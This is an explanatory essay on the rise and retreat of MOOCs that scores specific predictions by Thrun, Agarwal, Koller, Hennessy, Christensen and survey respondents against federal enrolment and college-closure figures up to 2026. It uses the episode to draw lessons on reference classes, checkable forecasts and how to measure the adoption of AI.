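# What the rise and fall of MOOC hype teaches about forecasting AI adoption

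## What were MOOCs, and what became of them?

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is a course on the internet that anyone can join, usually a mix of recorded video and machine-graded exercises. MOOCs became fashionable after about 160,000 people signed up for a free Stanford University class on artificial intelligence in the autumn of 2011. Over the next two years, many prominent people in education, technology and the press predicted that MOOCs would replace or bankrupt much of higher education, but this did not happen. At the end of 2026, the biggest MOOC companies sell job training to individuals and employers and help universities run online degrees, and universities still decide who gets a degree. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) recommended the episode to policymakers as a cautionary tale for the next heavily promoted technology in education, and gave artificial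 intelligence as their first example.

### How a MOOC works

MOOCs had a standard form by 2012, when *Massive Open Online Courses Are Multiplying at a Rapid Pace* (Pappano, 2012) described it in the *New York Times*. A professor records the lectures in pieces of 8 to 12 minutes. Each video pauses perhaps twice for a quiz question or, in a programming class, for the student to write code, and software marks the answer immediately. There may be homework and a final exam. Students ask one another questions on discussion boards, which teaching assistants may or may not monitor. Those who pass get a certificate.

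An ordinary online course of the time charged tuition, carried university credit and took a few dozen students, so that the instructor could answer their questions. A MOOC was usually free and carried no credit. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor whose machine learning course was one of the first MOOCs, issued certificates in his own name rather than Stanford's. It was therefore unclear from the start whether a MOOC certificate was a credential, meaning that employers or other institutions would accept it as proof of learning.

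Registering for a MOOC took about five minutes. The large numbers that made MOOCs famous counted everyone who registered, including people who never opened the course.

MOOCs were attractive because they could teach many more students at little extra cost. If a course costs F to make and c to deliver to each student, the cost per head with N students is F/N + c. If F is $200,000 (an invented figure), a class of 40 costs $5,000 a head and a class of 100,000 costs $2 a head, plus c in each case. On a campus c is substantial, because a bigger class eventually needs another room and more people to teach and mark. In a MOOC c is little more than the cost of sending video to one more computer and running a program over one more set of answers. Levin (2024), in *Online Learning & the Transformation of Global Higher Education*, attributes this to the absence of a live instructor. Students in any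 time zone can work through the same material whenever they like, so one professor can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Levin, a former president of Yale, ran the MOOC company Coursera from 2014 to 2017 and is not neutral, but the point about cost is hard to dispute.

It holds only for the parts of teaching that need no person, though. Software could mark a multiple-choice test or a piece of code, but in 2012 it could not be trusted with an essay, so Coursera asked students to mark each other's work. Five classmates graded each assignment, and its author graded five in return. The number of markers therefore grew as fast as the marking, but peer grading went badly in some early courses. *The Year of the MOOC* (2012), a long review on the blog Hack Education, reports that students did not know how to give feedback, that language barriers got in the way, and that some instructors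 dropped the exercise. Personal help has the same problem. Weller (2020), in *25 Years of Ed Tech*, concludes that support for students is the key element of online teaching and that nobody can provide it cheaply. Once a course needs people to answer students, c is no longer close to zero.

### The courses of 2008 and the courses of 2011

Distance teaching is much older than MOOCs. Levin dates the Open University's televised courses in Britain to 1971 and the first fully online degrees at the University of Phoenix to the end of the 1980s. By 2012, about 7 million students were taking at least one online course through an American university.

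The Canadian educator Dave Cormier coined the word MOOC in 2008. That year George Siemens and Stephen Downes taught a course called "Connectivism and Connective Knowledge" at the University of Manitoba. Twenty-odd students paid tuition, and over 2,300 more followed an open version for free. The course had little in common with later MOOCs. Participants wrote on their own blogs and sites, Downes's software collected their posts, and the organisers expected people to make and share things more than to absorb a syllabus. In 2012 Downes proposed calling experimental courses like this one cMOOCs, with the c standing for "connectivist", and calling the lecture-and-quiz courses then in the news xMOOCs. The famous forecasts were about xMOOCs, which is what "MOOC" now usually means.

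MOOCs began with three free computer science courses that Stanford put online in the autumn of 2011. Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig, who both also worked at Google, taught the one on artificial intelligence. EdSurge's *Hardly Artificial Interest* reported 160,000 sign-ups by the time teaching started on 10 October, compared with 175 Stanford students who took the class in person. Three weeks in, 35,000 of the online students had handed in all their homework. Most people at the time saw this as a triumph, though it could also be read as a warning.

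### From 2012 to 2026

Thrun left Stanford in January 2012 to start a company called Udacity. In April Ng and a Stanford colleague, Daphne Koller, officially launched another company, Coursera, which offered courses from partner universities. In May Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each put in $30 million to create edX, a non-profit led by the MIT professor Anant Agarwal. Universities joined quickly, as much from fear of being left out as from conviction. In June the governing board of the University of Virginia dismissed its president, Teresa Sullivan, then reinstated her after an outcry. Emails later showed that the board had dismissed her partly because it thought she was moving too slowly on MOOCs. By November Coursera had 33 university partners and 1.7 million students. Twelve British universities followed in December with a platform called FutureLearn. The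 *New York Times* called 2012 the year of the MOOC, and commentators warned universities that they had 10 to 15 years to overhaul their business models or fail.

Enthusiasm for MOOCs faded in 2013. By Weller's account, it had become clear that about one registered student in ten finished a course, most of those who succeeded already had a good education, and nobody had found a business model that covered the costs. In January, San José State University in California began a much-publicised pilot with Udacity in which campus staff supplemented the online material, but it was effectively over by December. Udacity turned to corporate training and joined the Georgia Institute of Technology in offering an online master's degree for about $7,000, which was cheap but neither free nor open to all. Coursera began to charge for certificates the same year, and Levin recalls that courses in business,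 technology and data science brought in over 80 per cent of the revenue.

Free access then shrank gradually. Coursera began charging for graded assignments, and Class Central, a site that catalogues online courses, records that FutureLearn did much the same in March 2017 and also closed its material to free users two weeks after a course ended. EdX was the last of the three to restrict free access. From December 2018, according to Campus Technology's *MOOC Operator EdX Solidifies Paywall* (2019), only paying students could have their work graded or keep access once a course had finished, though most edX courses can still be followed free, without grades or a certificate. Hannan later announced for Coursera, in *Introducing Coursera's new course preview experience*, that a free first module would replace the option of following a whole course without paying.

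In October 2018 edX became the last of the large platforms to announce fully online professional master's degrees with university partners. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente saw this as a return to the older business of online program managers, companies that had for two decades built, marketed or run online degrees for universities in return for a share of tuition or a fee. The MOOC platforms planned to compete with these companies on price, mostly through bigger classes, more automatic grading and less contact with instructors. The platforms' degrees cost a quarter to a half as much as a typical American online professional degree. An accounting master's from Indiana cost $21,000, and an MBA from Illinois cost $22,000.

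The pandemic was the largest trial of online teaching, but only part of it involved MOOCs. Universities that closed their campuses in 2020 mostly moved their own classes onto video calls, with the same teachers and students, and Levin regards this as a temporary arrangement. MOOC platforms also grew. By the end of 2022 Coursera had 118 million registered learners, a total rising by 22 per cent a year. It is difficult to judge how much of that growth the pandemic caused, because a running total can only go up. In November 2021 the online program manager 2U acquired edX, until then a venture of Harvard and MIT (Campus Technology, *2U Completes Acquisition of EdX, Announces New Programs*, 2021).

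Coursera (2026) counted 205 million registered learners at the end of March 2026. In May it merged with Udemy, a marketplace where individual instructors sell courses, and said the combined company reached over 290 million learners. Edgeman's *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) put the company's paid subscribers at 1.6 million in the third quarter. That is roughly one for every 180 registered learners, although employers buy access for many others. Revenue was $377 million, about 3 per cent less than the two businesses had earned a year earlier. On 10 November, Eastmoney's *Coursera将裁减约10%的全球员工* (2026) reported that Coursera would cut about 10 per cent of its staff worldwide and put the severance bill at $14 million to $17 million.

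Two of the founders have moved on to AI. In July Coursera invested $100 million in LearnVector, Ng's AI tutoring start-up, for a third of the company (Dina, 2026, *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m*). Agarwal has left a senior post at 2U to run Grady, a company whose software grades students' work. In *A New Chapter in a Lifelong Mission*, Agarwal (2026) compares the arrival of AI to the invention of the printing press, and recalls telling an audience in 2013, a year after founding edX, that he wanted to "re-imagine education".

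### What the episode can teach

The MOOC years give forecasters a set of confident public predictions about how fast institutions would change, now old enough to check, and a good record of what people could have known when they made those predictions. Pappano's article, though enthusiastic, reported that few students stuck with a course and gave Ng's own numbers. There was older evidence too. Around 2000, Columbia launched an online venture called Fathom, and Oxford, Stanford and Yale launched another called AllLearn. Levin, who was president of Yale at the time, notes that neither reached scale or commercial viability.

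A forecaster cannot tell from one episode how often such predictions fail. Estimating that requires a reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable, and a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in those cases. MOOCs are only one such case, and people remember them partly because the predictions about them failed so visibly.

A prediction must also be specific enough to check, with a date, a measure and a threshold, for example "at least 500 American colleges will close by the end of 2025". Agarwal's description of 2012 as "the year of disruption" has a date but no measure or threshold, so nobody can say whether it came true.

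Much of the confusion over MOOCs came from treating sign-ups as use. Adoption means any use of a technology by a person or organisation in a stated period, so a university that put one course on Coursera in 2012 adopted MOOCs that year. Intensity of use is how much of the adopters' work or time involves the technology. If the university taught two thousand other courses in ordinary classrooms, its intensity of use was close to zero. Registering may not even count as adoption, since 52 per cent of those who registered for the Harvard and MIT courses that Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente studied never entered the course. AI adopters can also differ widely in intensity. An office where one person consults a chatbot once a month and an office where software agents write most of the code are both adopters.

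Innovations also differ in how they affect institutions. An innovation is absorbed when institutions use it while keeping control of funding, staffing and credentials. The Illinois MBA, for example, uses a new platform, but the university still awards the degree. An innovation is transformative when it changes who provides, pays for or certifies a service, as MOOCs would have done if employers had begun accepting a Udacity certificate in place of a bachelor's degree. Disruptive innovation, a term that the business scholar Clayton Christensen made famous and MOOC promoters used freely, is narrower. In his theory, a cheaper, simpler product starts with customers whom established providers neglect, improves, and eventually displaces those providers.

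Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente judged that existing systems had "domesticated" MOOCs, which is close to saying that universities absorbed them. Levin agrees that campuses changed little but sees a revolution in the many millions of people outside universities who now take courses. These accounts rest partly on different numbers. By the end of 2022, four-fifths of Coursera's learners lived outside North America, whereas in the Harvard and MIT data, which stop in 2018, nearly all the growth came from the world's most affluent countries. Neither set of figures directly measures who provides, pays for or certifies the courses.

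If any use of MOOCs has been transformative, it is probably the entry-level certificates that Google and other companies sell through Coursera for $39 or $49 a month. In these programmes a company, instead of a university, both teaches and certifies the students, and nearly 6 million people had enrolled by the end of 2022. In a survey that Levin cites, 86 per cent of employers agreed that short credentials of this general kind strengthen a job application, but that does not mean they would accept one instead of a degree.

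## What was predicted for MOOCs, and how did the predictions score?

Most of the famous MOOC predictions either had no deadline or have one that is still decades away. Of those due by December 2026, the boldest were wrong. One prediction about online study came true in 2020, but only because the pandemic closed campuses. Predictions that little would change were right until the closures, then failed.

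### What the founders and their critics predicted

Thrun made the two best-known predictions in March 2012, as reported in Leckart's (2012) *Wired* article, *The Stanford Education Experiment Could Change Higher Learning Forever*. He predicted that within 10 years, job applicants would boast of their Udacity degrees, and that within 50 years, only 10 institutions in the world would still deliver higher education and Udacity might be one of them.

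The deadline for Thrun's prediction about Udacity degrees passed in March 2022. The natural reading is that a Udacity qualification would serve the same purpose as a university degree, and on that reading the prediction was wrong. The master's degree that Udacity helped to build carries Georgia Tech's name. Udacity did sell a "nanodegree", a short job-focused programme, and MIT Technology Review counted some 3,000 graduates over two years, about 900 of whom had found related jobs. Some of them surely put the nanodegree on a CV, and since Thrun gave no number of applicants, that may be enough to make the prediction literally true.

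The claim about 10 institutions can't be scored until 2062, but we can work out the pace it implies. Federal data for autumn 2024 cover 5,615 institutions in the United States alone, according to *Post-Pandemic, Online Ed Has 'Staying Power'* (Palmer, 2026). For only 10 to be left by 2062, about 15 per cent of the remaining institutions would have to disappear every year, starting now. The rate for the whole world would be higher. Another obstacle is that research universities do much besides teaching, and somebody else would have to take on that work (Hack Education, 2013). Thrun later predicted a much smaller change, telling Fortune (2016) that he expected traditional colleges to continue, with services like Udacity running alongside them for people who want to keep learning.

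Agarwal's prediction had the nearest deadline. On 2 November 2012, Pappano quoted him as saying that "a year from now, campuses will give credit for people with edX certificates". In February 2013 The Tech (2013), MIT's student newspaper, reported that edX's partner universities were not yet doing so. Agarwal told Mitra (2013), in *I Want to Teach Engineering to a Billion*, that San José State students who used an edX course did earn credit, but from their own university, where they paid tuition and a local professor taught them using the edX material as a modern textbook. On 17 September, about six weeks before the deadline, Lewin (2013) wrote in the *New York Times* article *Online Classes Move Closer to Degree Programs* that edX and Coursera courses still carried no academic credit. Agarwal did not say how many campuses he meant, so credit at a single campus might technically have fulfilled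 the prediction, but on any ordinary reading it was wrong.

Coursera's founders were more careful about the fate of universities than their slogans suggest. In May 2012 the blog Apt. 11D (2012) quoted Koller warning that a tsunami was coming "whether we like it or not" and that it was better to surf. The image came from John Hennessy, then president of Stanford. By August, according to *What I Learned From Daphne Koller* (2012), a blogger's account of one of her talks, she was making the much milder forecast that free courses would eliminate large lecture classes but not universities.

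*Coursera co-founder says educational revolution is here* (Illinois News Bureau) reports a speech Koller gave at the University of Illinois on 1 November, evidently in 2013, since Coursera then had 6 million users. Koller said Coursera planned a full university curriculum within three to five years and would not offer degrees. Koller was right about degrees, which the partner universities still award themselves. The curriculum prediction is harder to judge because Koller did not say what a full curriculum would contain. Levin, who ran Coursera by then, told Fortune (2015) that the company was still expanding the market rather than replacing anyone. Three-quarters of its learners were over 22.

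Some outsiders went further than the founders. Nathan Harden predicted in The American Interest (2013) that half of the roughly 4,500 American colleges would disappear within fifty years, which would require an average of about 45 closures or mergers a year over fifty years. Clayton Christensen predicted a similar collapse sooner.

People who doubted these predictions are harder to find in the press of the time, but many answered a survey that the Pew Research Center and Elon University ran in autumn 2011. Steve Jones, a professor of communication at the University of Illinois-Chicago, wrote that "by 2020 not much will have changed". Mark Franklin, who ran computing services at Dartmouth's engineering school, wanted to see tablets replace textbooks in every backpack and fast connections across every campus, but he did not expect them by 2020 and suggested "Maybe 2050" instead.

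Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012), which collects signed answers, has the best-argued doubts. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, argued that online video would not replace classrooms because videocassettes had not replaced lectures. This simple base-rate argument has held up. Rob Scott, then chief technology officer at Nokia, expected that an MBA from Wharton or Harvard would still require much the same work in 2020. Two years after the survey, Wharton offered a fair test of that idea. Lewin reported that it had put most of its first-year MBA courses on Coursera without credit, so people could take the courses for free but still had to pay for an MBA.

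| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Measure | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jones, autumn 2011 | Not much will have changed in higher education | 2020 | None given | Right in autumn 2019, wrong in autumn 2020 |
| Mark Franklin, autumn 2011 | Tablets and fast networks will not have reached every student and campus | 2020 | "Every" student and campus | Almost impossible to lose: one exception is enough |
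| Jerry Michalski, consultant, autumn 2011 | A vast majority of students will choose cheaper, more practical alternatives | 2020, with a hedge that it might take longer | College enrolment is the nearest | Wrong: US enrolment fell 5% between 2012 and 2019 |
| Bryan Alexander, education researcher, autumn 2011 | Online will be the default way to learn | 2020 | Share of students learning online | Wrong in autumn 2019, briefly right in autumn 2020 |
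| Sebastian Thrun, March 2012 | Job applicants will tout Udacity degrees | March 2022 | None given | Wrong, unless a nanodegree on a CV counts |
| Sebastian Thrun, March 2012 | Only 10 institutions in the world will deliver higher education | March 2062 | Number of institutions | Not due, and far off the pace |
| John Hennessy, 2012 | A tsunami is coming | None | None | No way to score it |
| Daphne Koller, August 2012 | Free courses will end large lectures but not universities | None | Number of large lectures | Universities survive; no date for the lectures |
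| Anant Agarwal, November 2012 | Campuses will give credit for edX certificates | November 2013 | Credit granted | Wrong |
| David Stavens, Udacity co-founder, November 2012 | "We are only 5 to 10 percent of the way there" | None | None | No way to score it |
| Nathan Harden, 2013 | Half of US colleges will disappear | 2063 | Number of colleges | Not due |
| Daphne Koller, November 2013 | Coursera will have a full university curriculum and offer no degrees | 2016 to 2018 | "Full" left undefined | Right about degrees, unclear about the curriculum |

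### The Pew and Elon survey

The survey asked 1,021 people to choose between two descriptions of higher education in 2020 and explain their choice, so their predictions can now be checked. Pew Research Center's *Bricks and clicks* reports that 60 per cent chose the description in which higher education would be "quite different from the way it is today", and 39 per cent chose the one in which it would be much the same.

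These figures are weaker evidence of what experts expected than they look. Respondents opted in after an email, a conference invitation or a link on social media, so Pew could not calculate a margin of error, and the results describe only those who answered. Four in ten were research scientists or worked for a college or university. Pew wrote the two scenarios to provoke thought, not as formal forecasts. Many people who picked the scenario of large change said they were voting for what they hoped would happen and expected something closer to the other one. Pamela Rutledge, a psychologist, called her own choice "more wishful than predictive". The share who expected large change was therefore below 60 per cent, by an unknown amount. Elon's page on the same survey describes the respondents as "fairly evenly split".

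The majority's scenario also packed several predictions into one paragraph. Besides being "quite different" in general, higher education would see:

- mass adoption of teleconferencing and distance learning
- a transition to hybrid classes, which combine online work with fewer meetings on campus
- a shift of many learning activities to individual, just-in-time study
- assessment at most universities that took more account of individual outcomes
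- graduation requirements that moved significantly towards customised outcomes.

A respondent who believed strongly in hybrid classes and not at all in customised degrees had to accept or reject the whole bundle.

We can test the distance-learning prediction directly against American enrolment data, but the hybrid one only roughly. Since autumn 2012, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, has counted students by how much of their study is online. The baseline in the table below comes from its *Number and percentage of students enrolled in degree-granting postsecondary institutions* (2013), and the figures for 2019 to 2023 come from later editions (NCES 2020, 2022, 2024). The 2024 figures come from the newsletter On EdTech, which selects colleges slightly differently, so a figure can differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

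| Autumn | Students (millions) | At least one online course | Only online courses | Both online and in person | No online courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 20.6 | 26.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 73.6% |
| 2019 | 19.6 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 19.7% | 62.8% |
| 2020 | 19.0 | 74.7% | 46.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| 2021 | 18.7 | 60.1% | 30.3% | 29.7% | 39.9% |
| 2022 | 18.6 | 54.2% | 26.4% | 27.9% | 45.8% |
| 2023 | 19.0 | 54.1% | 26.1% | 28.0% | 45.9% |
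| 2024 | 19.6 | 54.8% | 26.5% | 28.2% | 45.2% |

The 2012 row amounts to 5.4 million online students, fewer than the 7 million Levin gives for about the same time. NCES counts students taking any kind of distance course at degree-granting colleges. It leaves out Coursera students who are not enrolled at such a college, so the table measures the spread of online study and gives little information about MOOCs.

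**Mass adoption of distance learning.** The scenario gave no threshold for "mass", and one respondent warned that the answer could depend on the definition. If a quarter of students is enough, the prediction had come true by autumn 2012. If half is needed, it had not come true by autumn 2019, the last count before the deadline, when 37.2 per cent of students took an online course.

The method of counting matters almost as much as the threshold. The autumn count is usually taken in mid-October and misses people who study online only in winter, spring or summer. NCES later began to count everyone who enrolled at any point in a year. By that measure, On EdTech found that 51.8 per cent of students took at least one online course in 2019–20. That year ended in June 2020, so it includes some courses that moved online when campuses closed, and On EdTech suspects they explain part of the gap between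 the two counts. Even so, a forecast of "half of students by 2020" could be right or wrong depending on which federal count is used.

Then the pandemic made the prediction true by almost any standard. In autumn 2020 three-quarters of students took at least one course online, and nearly half took all their courses online. The survey's respondents had mostly expected universities to move because of money. Mike Liebhold of the Institute for the Future, for example, thought classroom teaching would become "decreasingly viable financially". Campuses instead went online because a virus made classrooms dangerous. The outcome therefore counts in the forecasters' favour, but it is almost no evidence of whether they understood universities.

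The share fell back afterwards, though not to its earlier trend. Between 2012 and 2019 it rose by about 1.5 points a year. At that rate it would have reached roughly 45 per cent in 2024 and passed half around 2028, but it has stayed near 54 per cent since 2022. According to On EdTech, the pandemic permanently raised the level of online study, and three steady years are consistent with that. It also reported that, counted over the full year, 66 per cent of students took some online courses in 2024–25 and 31 per cent took only online courses. The prediction of mass adoption has therefore come true, but some years late and with a large boost from the pandemic, which nobody in the survey forecast.

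**Hybrid classes.** The federal categories sort students by whole courses, so a student with four ordinary lectures and one fully online course falls into the mixed group without ever attending a hybrid class. That group grew from 13.6 per cent of students in 2012 to 19.7 per cent in 2019 and has stayed at about 28 per cent since 2020. The growth is consistent with the prediction, but it doesn't show how much hybrid classes spread.

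**Individual study, assessment and graduation rules.** Enrolment figures can't settle these predictions, and the scenario gave no criteria for judging them. The closest to a success is Western Governors University, where students advance by showing mastery of the material rather than by time spent in class. On EdTech ranks it as the largest American institution by full-year enrolment, with more than 300,000 students. But the scenario was about "most universities", and most American degrees in 2020 still required a set number of credit hours, as they had in 2011.

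The minority's scenario was easier to check. In it, most universities in 2020 would still require most students to attend in person most of the time, in courses with many traditional lectures. This was clearly true in autumn 2019, when more than four in five students took at least one course in person and 63 per cent took all their courses in person, but it was clearly false in autumn 2020.

Part of the sceptics' reasoning was wrong, so the bad luck of a pandemic doesn't fully excuse them. Nikki Reynolds, who directed instructional technology at Hamilton College, argued that society moves much more slowly than technology and that professors disliked learning even a new version of their favourite tools. Professors may well have disliked learning new tools in 2020, but the share of students learning online doubled within a year. Universities had been able to move quickly all along but had seen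 no reason to. Sceptics who reasoned from what students want from a university did better. Matthew Allen, a professor of internet studies in Australia, expected more blending of online and campus learning but thought that, for the majority, university education would remain tied to a place. In autumn 2024, nearly three-quarters of American students still took at least one course in person.

A few very large online universities have emerged, but this is far from the 10 institutions Thrun predicted or the millions of students Harden expected Harvard to enrol. The same data show that 63 per cent of fully online students lived in the same state as their college in autumn 2023, up from 51 per cent in 2012, and fewer than 2 per cent lived outside the United States. For-profit colleges, which were early to offer online degrees, taught 35 per cent of fully online students in 2012 and 13 per cent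 in 2023. Most of the growth in online enrolment went to public and non-profit colleges, and most of it came from students in the same state.

### How retelling changed the predictions

Later accounts altered several of these predictions. The extract in Ladner (2012), in *The Way of the Future*, shows that Leckart paraphrased Thrun's two claims. *The MOOC revolution that wasn't* (2015) nevertheless printed the 50-year claim as a direct quotation from Thrun. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *MOOCs at 10* rounds the claim's date to 2060, which is harmless. The claim also circulates with a deadline of 2022, which belongs to the neighbouring sentence about Udacity degrees. This error makes a prediction that is not yet due look as if it has already failed.

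Hennessy's remark about a tsunami changed more as it was repeated. It first appeared in the *New Yorker* in 2012, and EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, traces the line about surfing to a later interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Hennessy was talking about online education in general. The account in The Almanac (2012), a local newspaper near Stanford, covered everything from simple video lectures to entire degrees. Rosenberger's *John L. Hennessy on ‘the Coming Tsunami in Educational Technology’* summarises a keynote from the same year that was equally broad and compared universities to newspapers and the music industry.

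People linked the remark to MOOCs almost at once, partly because Koller, a founder of Coursera, endorsed it. *MOOCs*, published by the teachers' union federation Education International, correctly quotes Hennessy as speaking about technology, but then calls the predicted tsunami a "ripple" because of MOOC completion rates. Jaschik (2015) corrected this in *Stanford president John L. Hennessy considers future of HE*, noting that Hennessy had never based the prediction on MOOCs alone.

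By 2015 Hennessy was joking that MOOCs "were the answer when we weren't sure what the question was". He thought online technology would dominate continuing and professional education, including many master's degrees, but not undergraduate education. That forecast has no deadline either, but enrolment has moved in its direction. The share of American graduate students who study only online rose from 22 per cent in 2012 to 39 per cent in 2023, while the undergraduate share reached 24 per cent. Hennessy looks foolish if judged on MOOCs, but he was talking about online education more broadly, and there he had a fair case, especially for graduate study.

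Something similar happened to the Pew and Elon survey. Pew's July 2012 summary says that many respondents saw rising costs pushing universities towards MOOCs such as those of Coursera and Udacity. But the respondents had answered in autumn 2011, before either company existed, and neither of the survey's scenarios mentions MOOCs. Pew described a forecast about online teaching using terms from the following summer, so it is a mistake to count the 60 per cent as believers in MOOCs.

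### Which predictions anyone could score

Agarwal's prediction is the only one in the table with both a near deadline and an outcome outsiders could check, and it was wrong. Thrun and Harden predicted things that anyone can count, but their deadlines were half a century away. The practical way to judge such claims early is to compare the yearly rate they imply, such as 15 per cent of institutions disappearing each year, with the actual rate.

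Many of the most quoted predictions are too vague to score. Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times* wrote, in a passage that MIT News reproduced, that nothing had more potential than MOOCs to make people rethink higher education. That could be true even if the potential were never realized. Clay Shirky, a writer on the internet, called Udacity higher education's Napster. Napster shut down within a few years but the music industry changed anyway, so the comparison would fit whether Udacity succeeded or failed. Stavens gave a number, "5 to 10 percent of the way there," but never defined the goal.

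Sceptics can also make safe predictions, usually by doubting a claim that contains a word like "every" or "completely". Franklin was almost certain to be right when he doubted that every campus would be fully connected, and Reynolds doubted only that technology would "completely remake" education in nine years.

Most of the survey's predictions had a date but no measure, which is easier to fix. For example, "Mass adoption of distance learning by 2020" could have been "At least half of students at American degree-granting institutions will take a distance course in autumn 2019, by the federal October count." That prediction would have been false, since the figure was 37.2 per cent. It would have been true if it had covered students who took a distance course at any time in the academic year 2019–20, when the figure was 51.8 per cent.

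## Did half of America's colleges close?

No. Roughly 18 per cent of American degree-granting colleges closed between 2013 and the end of 2026, and most of those were for-profit schools. Clayton Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, forecast that half would fail and repeated this for years in talks and interviews. He and Michael Horn also published a milder version. Over time the two men changed the number, the deadline and the meaning of failure, so one version proved right and another badly wrong.

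### One forecast, many versions

According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, Christensen initially predicted, at a Harvard gathering in about 2011, that the bottom quarter of the market would go out of business or merge within 10 to 15 years.

The figure of a half comes from an interview Clayton Christensen gave in early 2013, described in the blog post *Clayton Christensen on Disruption at Startup Grind 2013* (2013). *Christensen Scorecard* (Hill, 2019) quotes him as saying that in 15 years "maybe half of the universities will be in bankruptcy, including the state schools". EDUCAUSE's *Clayton Christensen* reproduces remarks from July in which he said he would be very surprised not to see "hundreds of universities in bankruptcy" within ten years.

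Later in 2013, he and Horn predicted more carefully in the *New York Times* that "the bottom 25% of every tier" would disappear or merge in the next 10 to 15 years (quoted in Horn, 2018, *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?*).

Christensen kept using the larger number anyway. In November 2014 he again predicted that half of universities would fail within 15 years, and EdSurge's *Clayton Christensen on Disruptions Both Personal and Business* (2014) told readers to check back in 2029. In 2017 an interviewer asked whether as many as half of colleges would be bankrupt or closed within a decade. He said yes, and added that he might bet on nine years instead of ten, which would move the deadline up from 2029 to 2026.

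Horn instead loosened the forecast. In 2018 he redefined it as a "failure rate" that combined closures, mergers, acquisitions and bankruptcies from which a college might emerge. In an interview for *The 'perfect storm' behind the recent college closings* (2019), he said he expected at least 25 per cent of colleges to fail in the next 15 to 20 years and thought 50 per cent "probably a little aggressive". Christensen died in January 2020. In a tally for the Christensen Institute, written in about 2024, Horn recalled that in 2018 he had also extended the forecast from 15 years to 20 and suggested counting "significant restructurings". He now called 20 years conservative and thought 15 might be enough. In an earlier column, excerpted by Legal Insurrection, the two wrote that they had "admittedly played with those predictions over time".

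### The closures, by type of college

Horn's tally uses official figures from NCES, which recorded 726 closures of degree-granting institutions from 2013–14 to 2022–23, or 15 per cent of the 4,724 that existed at the start. The period covers ten annual counts, though Horn calls it nine years. For-profit colleges made up 581 of the closures, or 80 per cent. Another 141 were private non-profits, about 8.4 per cent of that sector, and only four were public.

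The table below gives yearly closure rates, which make periods easier to compare. Each rate is the number of closures in a period divided by the sum of the college counts for each year of that period. Both counts come from NCES.

| Share closing per year | All colleges | Public | Private non-profit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 to 1999–2000 | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.45% | 2.5% |
| 2000–01 to 2012–13 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.34% | 0.8% |
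| 2013–14 to 2022–23 | 1.7% | 0.02% | 0.85% | 6.1% |

Half of all colleges would fail in 15 years if about 4.5 per cent of those remaining failed each year, and a quarter would fail if the rate were 1.9 per cent. For-profit colleges closed at a rate above 4.5 per cent. Non-profits closed at less than half the 1.9 per cent rate, although that was nearly double their rate in the 1990s and two and a half times their rate in the 2000s.

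The recent closure rate is high by the standards of the past 40 years, but the 1970s were about as bad for private colleges. In the ten years to 1978–79, 141 of them closed, or about 0.9 per cent a year, the same number as in Horn's decade. NCES did not separate non-profits from for-profits then, but nearly all private colleges were non-profit.

The for-profit figure depends heavily on what counts as one college. Hill points out that when a large for-profit chain such as Corinthian or ITT collapses, the data show dozens of closures, whereas a small New England college counts once. More than a third of the for-profit closures in the ten years fall in a single year, 2018–19. Other published totals differ widely. The Hechinger Report published a count of nearly 300 closures between 2008 and 2023 among colleges offering an associate degree or higher, while an earlier article there gave a total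 of 861 institutions closed between 2004 and 2021. Both figures came from the same association of state higher education officials.

### Up to the end of 2026

The federal closure table stops at 2022–23, so later closures have to be estimated. NCES recorded 32, 34 and 33 closures in the table's last three years. At that pace, about 130 more colleges would have closed over the following four years, bringing the total to about 860, or 18 per cent of the number of colleges in 2013. The sector was still shrinking. Moody (2024), in *Report Finds Higher Ed Sector Shrank by 2 Percent*, reported a net loss of 99 institutions in a year among all those eligible for federal student aid, a wider group that includes schools awarding no degrees.

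Horn found at least 60 public institutions that had merged, by what he called a "rough, unscientific count". Adding those and a few dozen later mergers to the closures raises the share slightly, to about a fifth of colleges.

There are better recent figures for non-profits. Kelchen, in *An Updated Look at the Financial Health of American Higher Education*, counts 17 closures announced in 2024, a record, and seven in 2025. Farrington (2026), in *9 Colleges Closing In 2026*, lists nine for this year up to 27 October, along with four completed mergers and six pending. These closures raise the total from 141 to 174, and including those from 2023 probably brings the share to about 11 per cent.

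In the 2024 tally, Horn wrote that 25 per cent of non-profits would have closed or merged if about 28 a year did so over the next nine years, and he asked whether anyone seriously thought that would not happen. So far the pace has been slower. Marcus (2026), in *Experts say higher education is an industry in turmoil*, puts closures and mergers in 2025 at nearly one every three weeks, or about 17 for the year, and Farrington's list for 2026 has 19, including pending mergers.

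### Scoring each version

| Version | Deadline | Counting every college | Counting only public and non-profit colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2011: bottom quarter closes or merges | 2021 to 2026 | Wrong, but not by much: about 20% | Wrong: about 8% |
| Early 2013: "maybe half" in bankruptcy | 2028 | Out of reach: about 18% have closed | Out of reach |
| July 2013: "hundreds" in bankruptcy | 2023 | Right, if closing counts as bankruptcy: 726 | Wrong: 145 |
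| *New York Times*, 2013: bottom 25% of every tier disappears or merges | 2023 to 2028 | Heading for about 22% by 2028 | Wrong for 2023, and nowhere near for 2028 |
| 2017: as many as half bankrupt or closed | 2026 to 2027 | Wrong: about 12% since 2017 | Wrong |
| Horn's extension: 25% close, merge or restructure | 2033 | On course, narrowly | Far off, unless restructurings count |

The projections assume 33 closures and 10 mergers a year. The last column counts merged public campuses as failures, which is a generous count of failures because students usually keep attending those campuses.

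The *New York Times* version forecast a quarter "of every tier", but Horn's tally leaves out that condition, and he replaced those words with an ellipsis when he quoted the sentence in 2024. Under that wording, extra closures among for-profits cannot make up for too few among public universities. The article as Horn quotes it does not define a tier. If a tier is a type of college, the forecast held easily for the for-profits and failed for the other two types. If it is a level of prestige, Horn himself abandoned the claim in 2018, when he wrote that the 200 most selective institutions would probably be unaffected.

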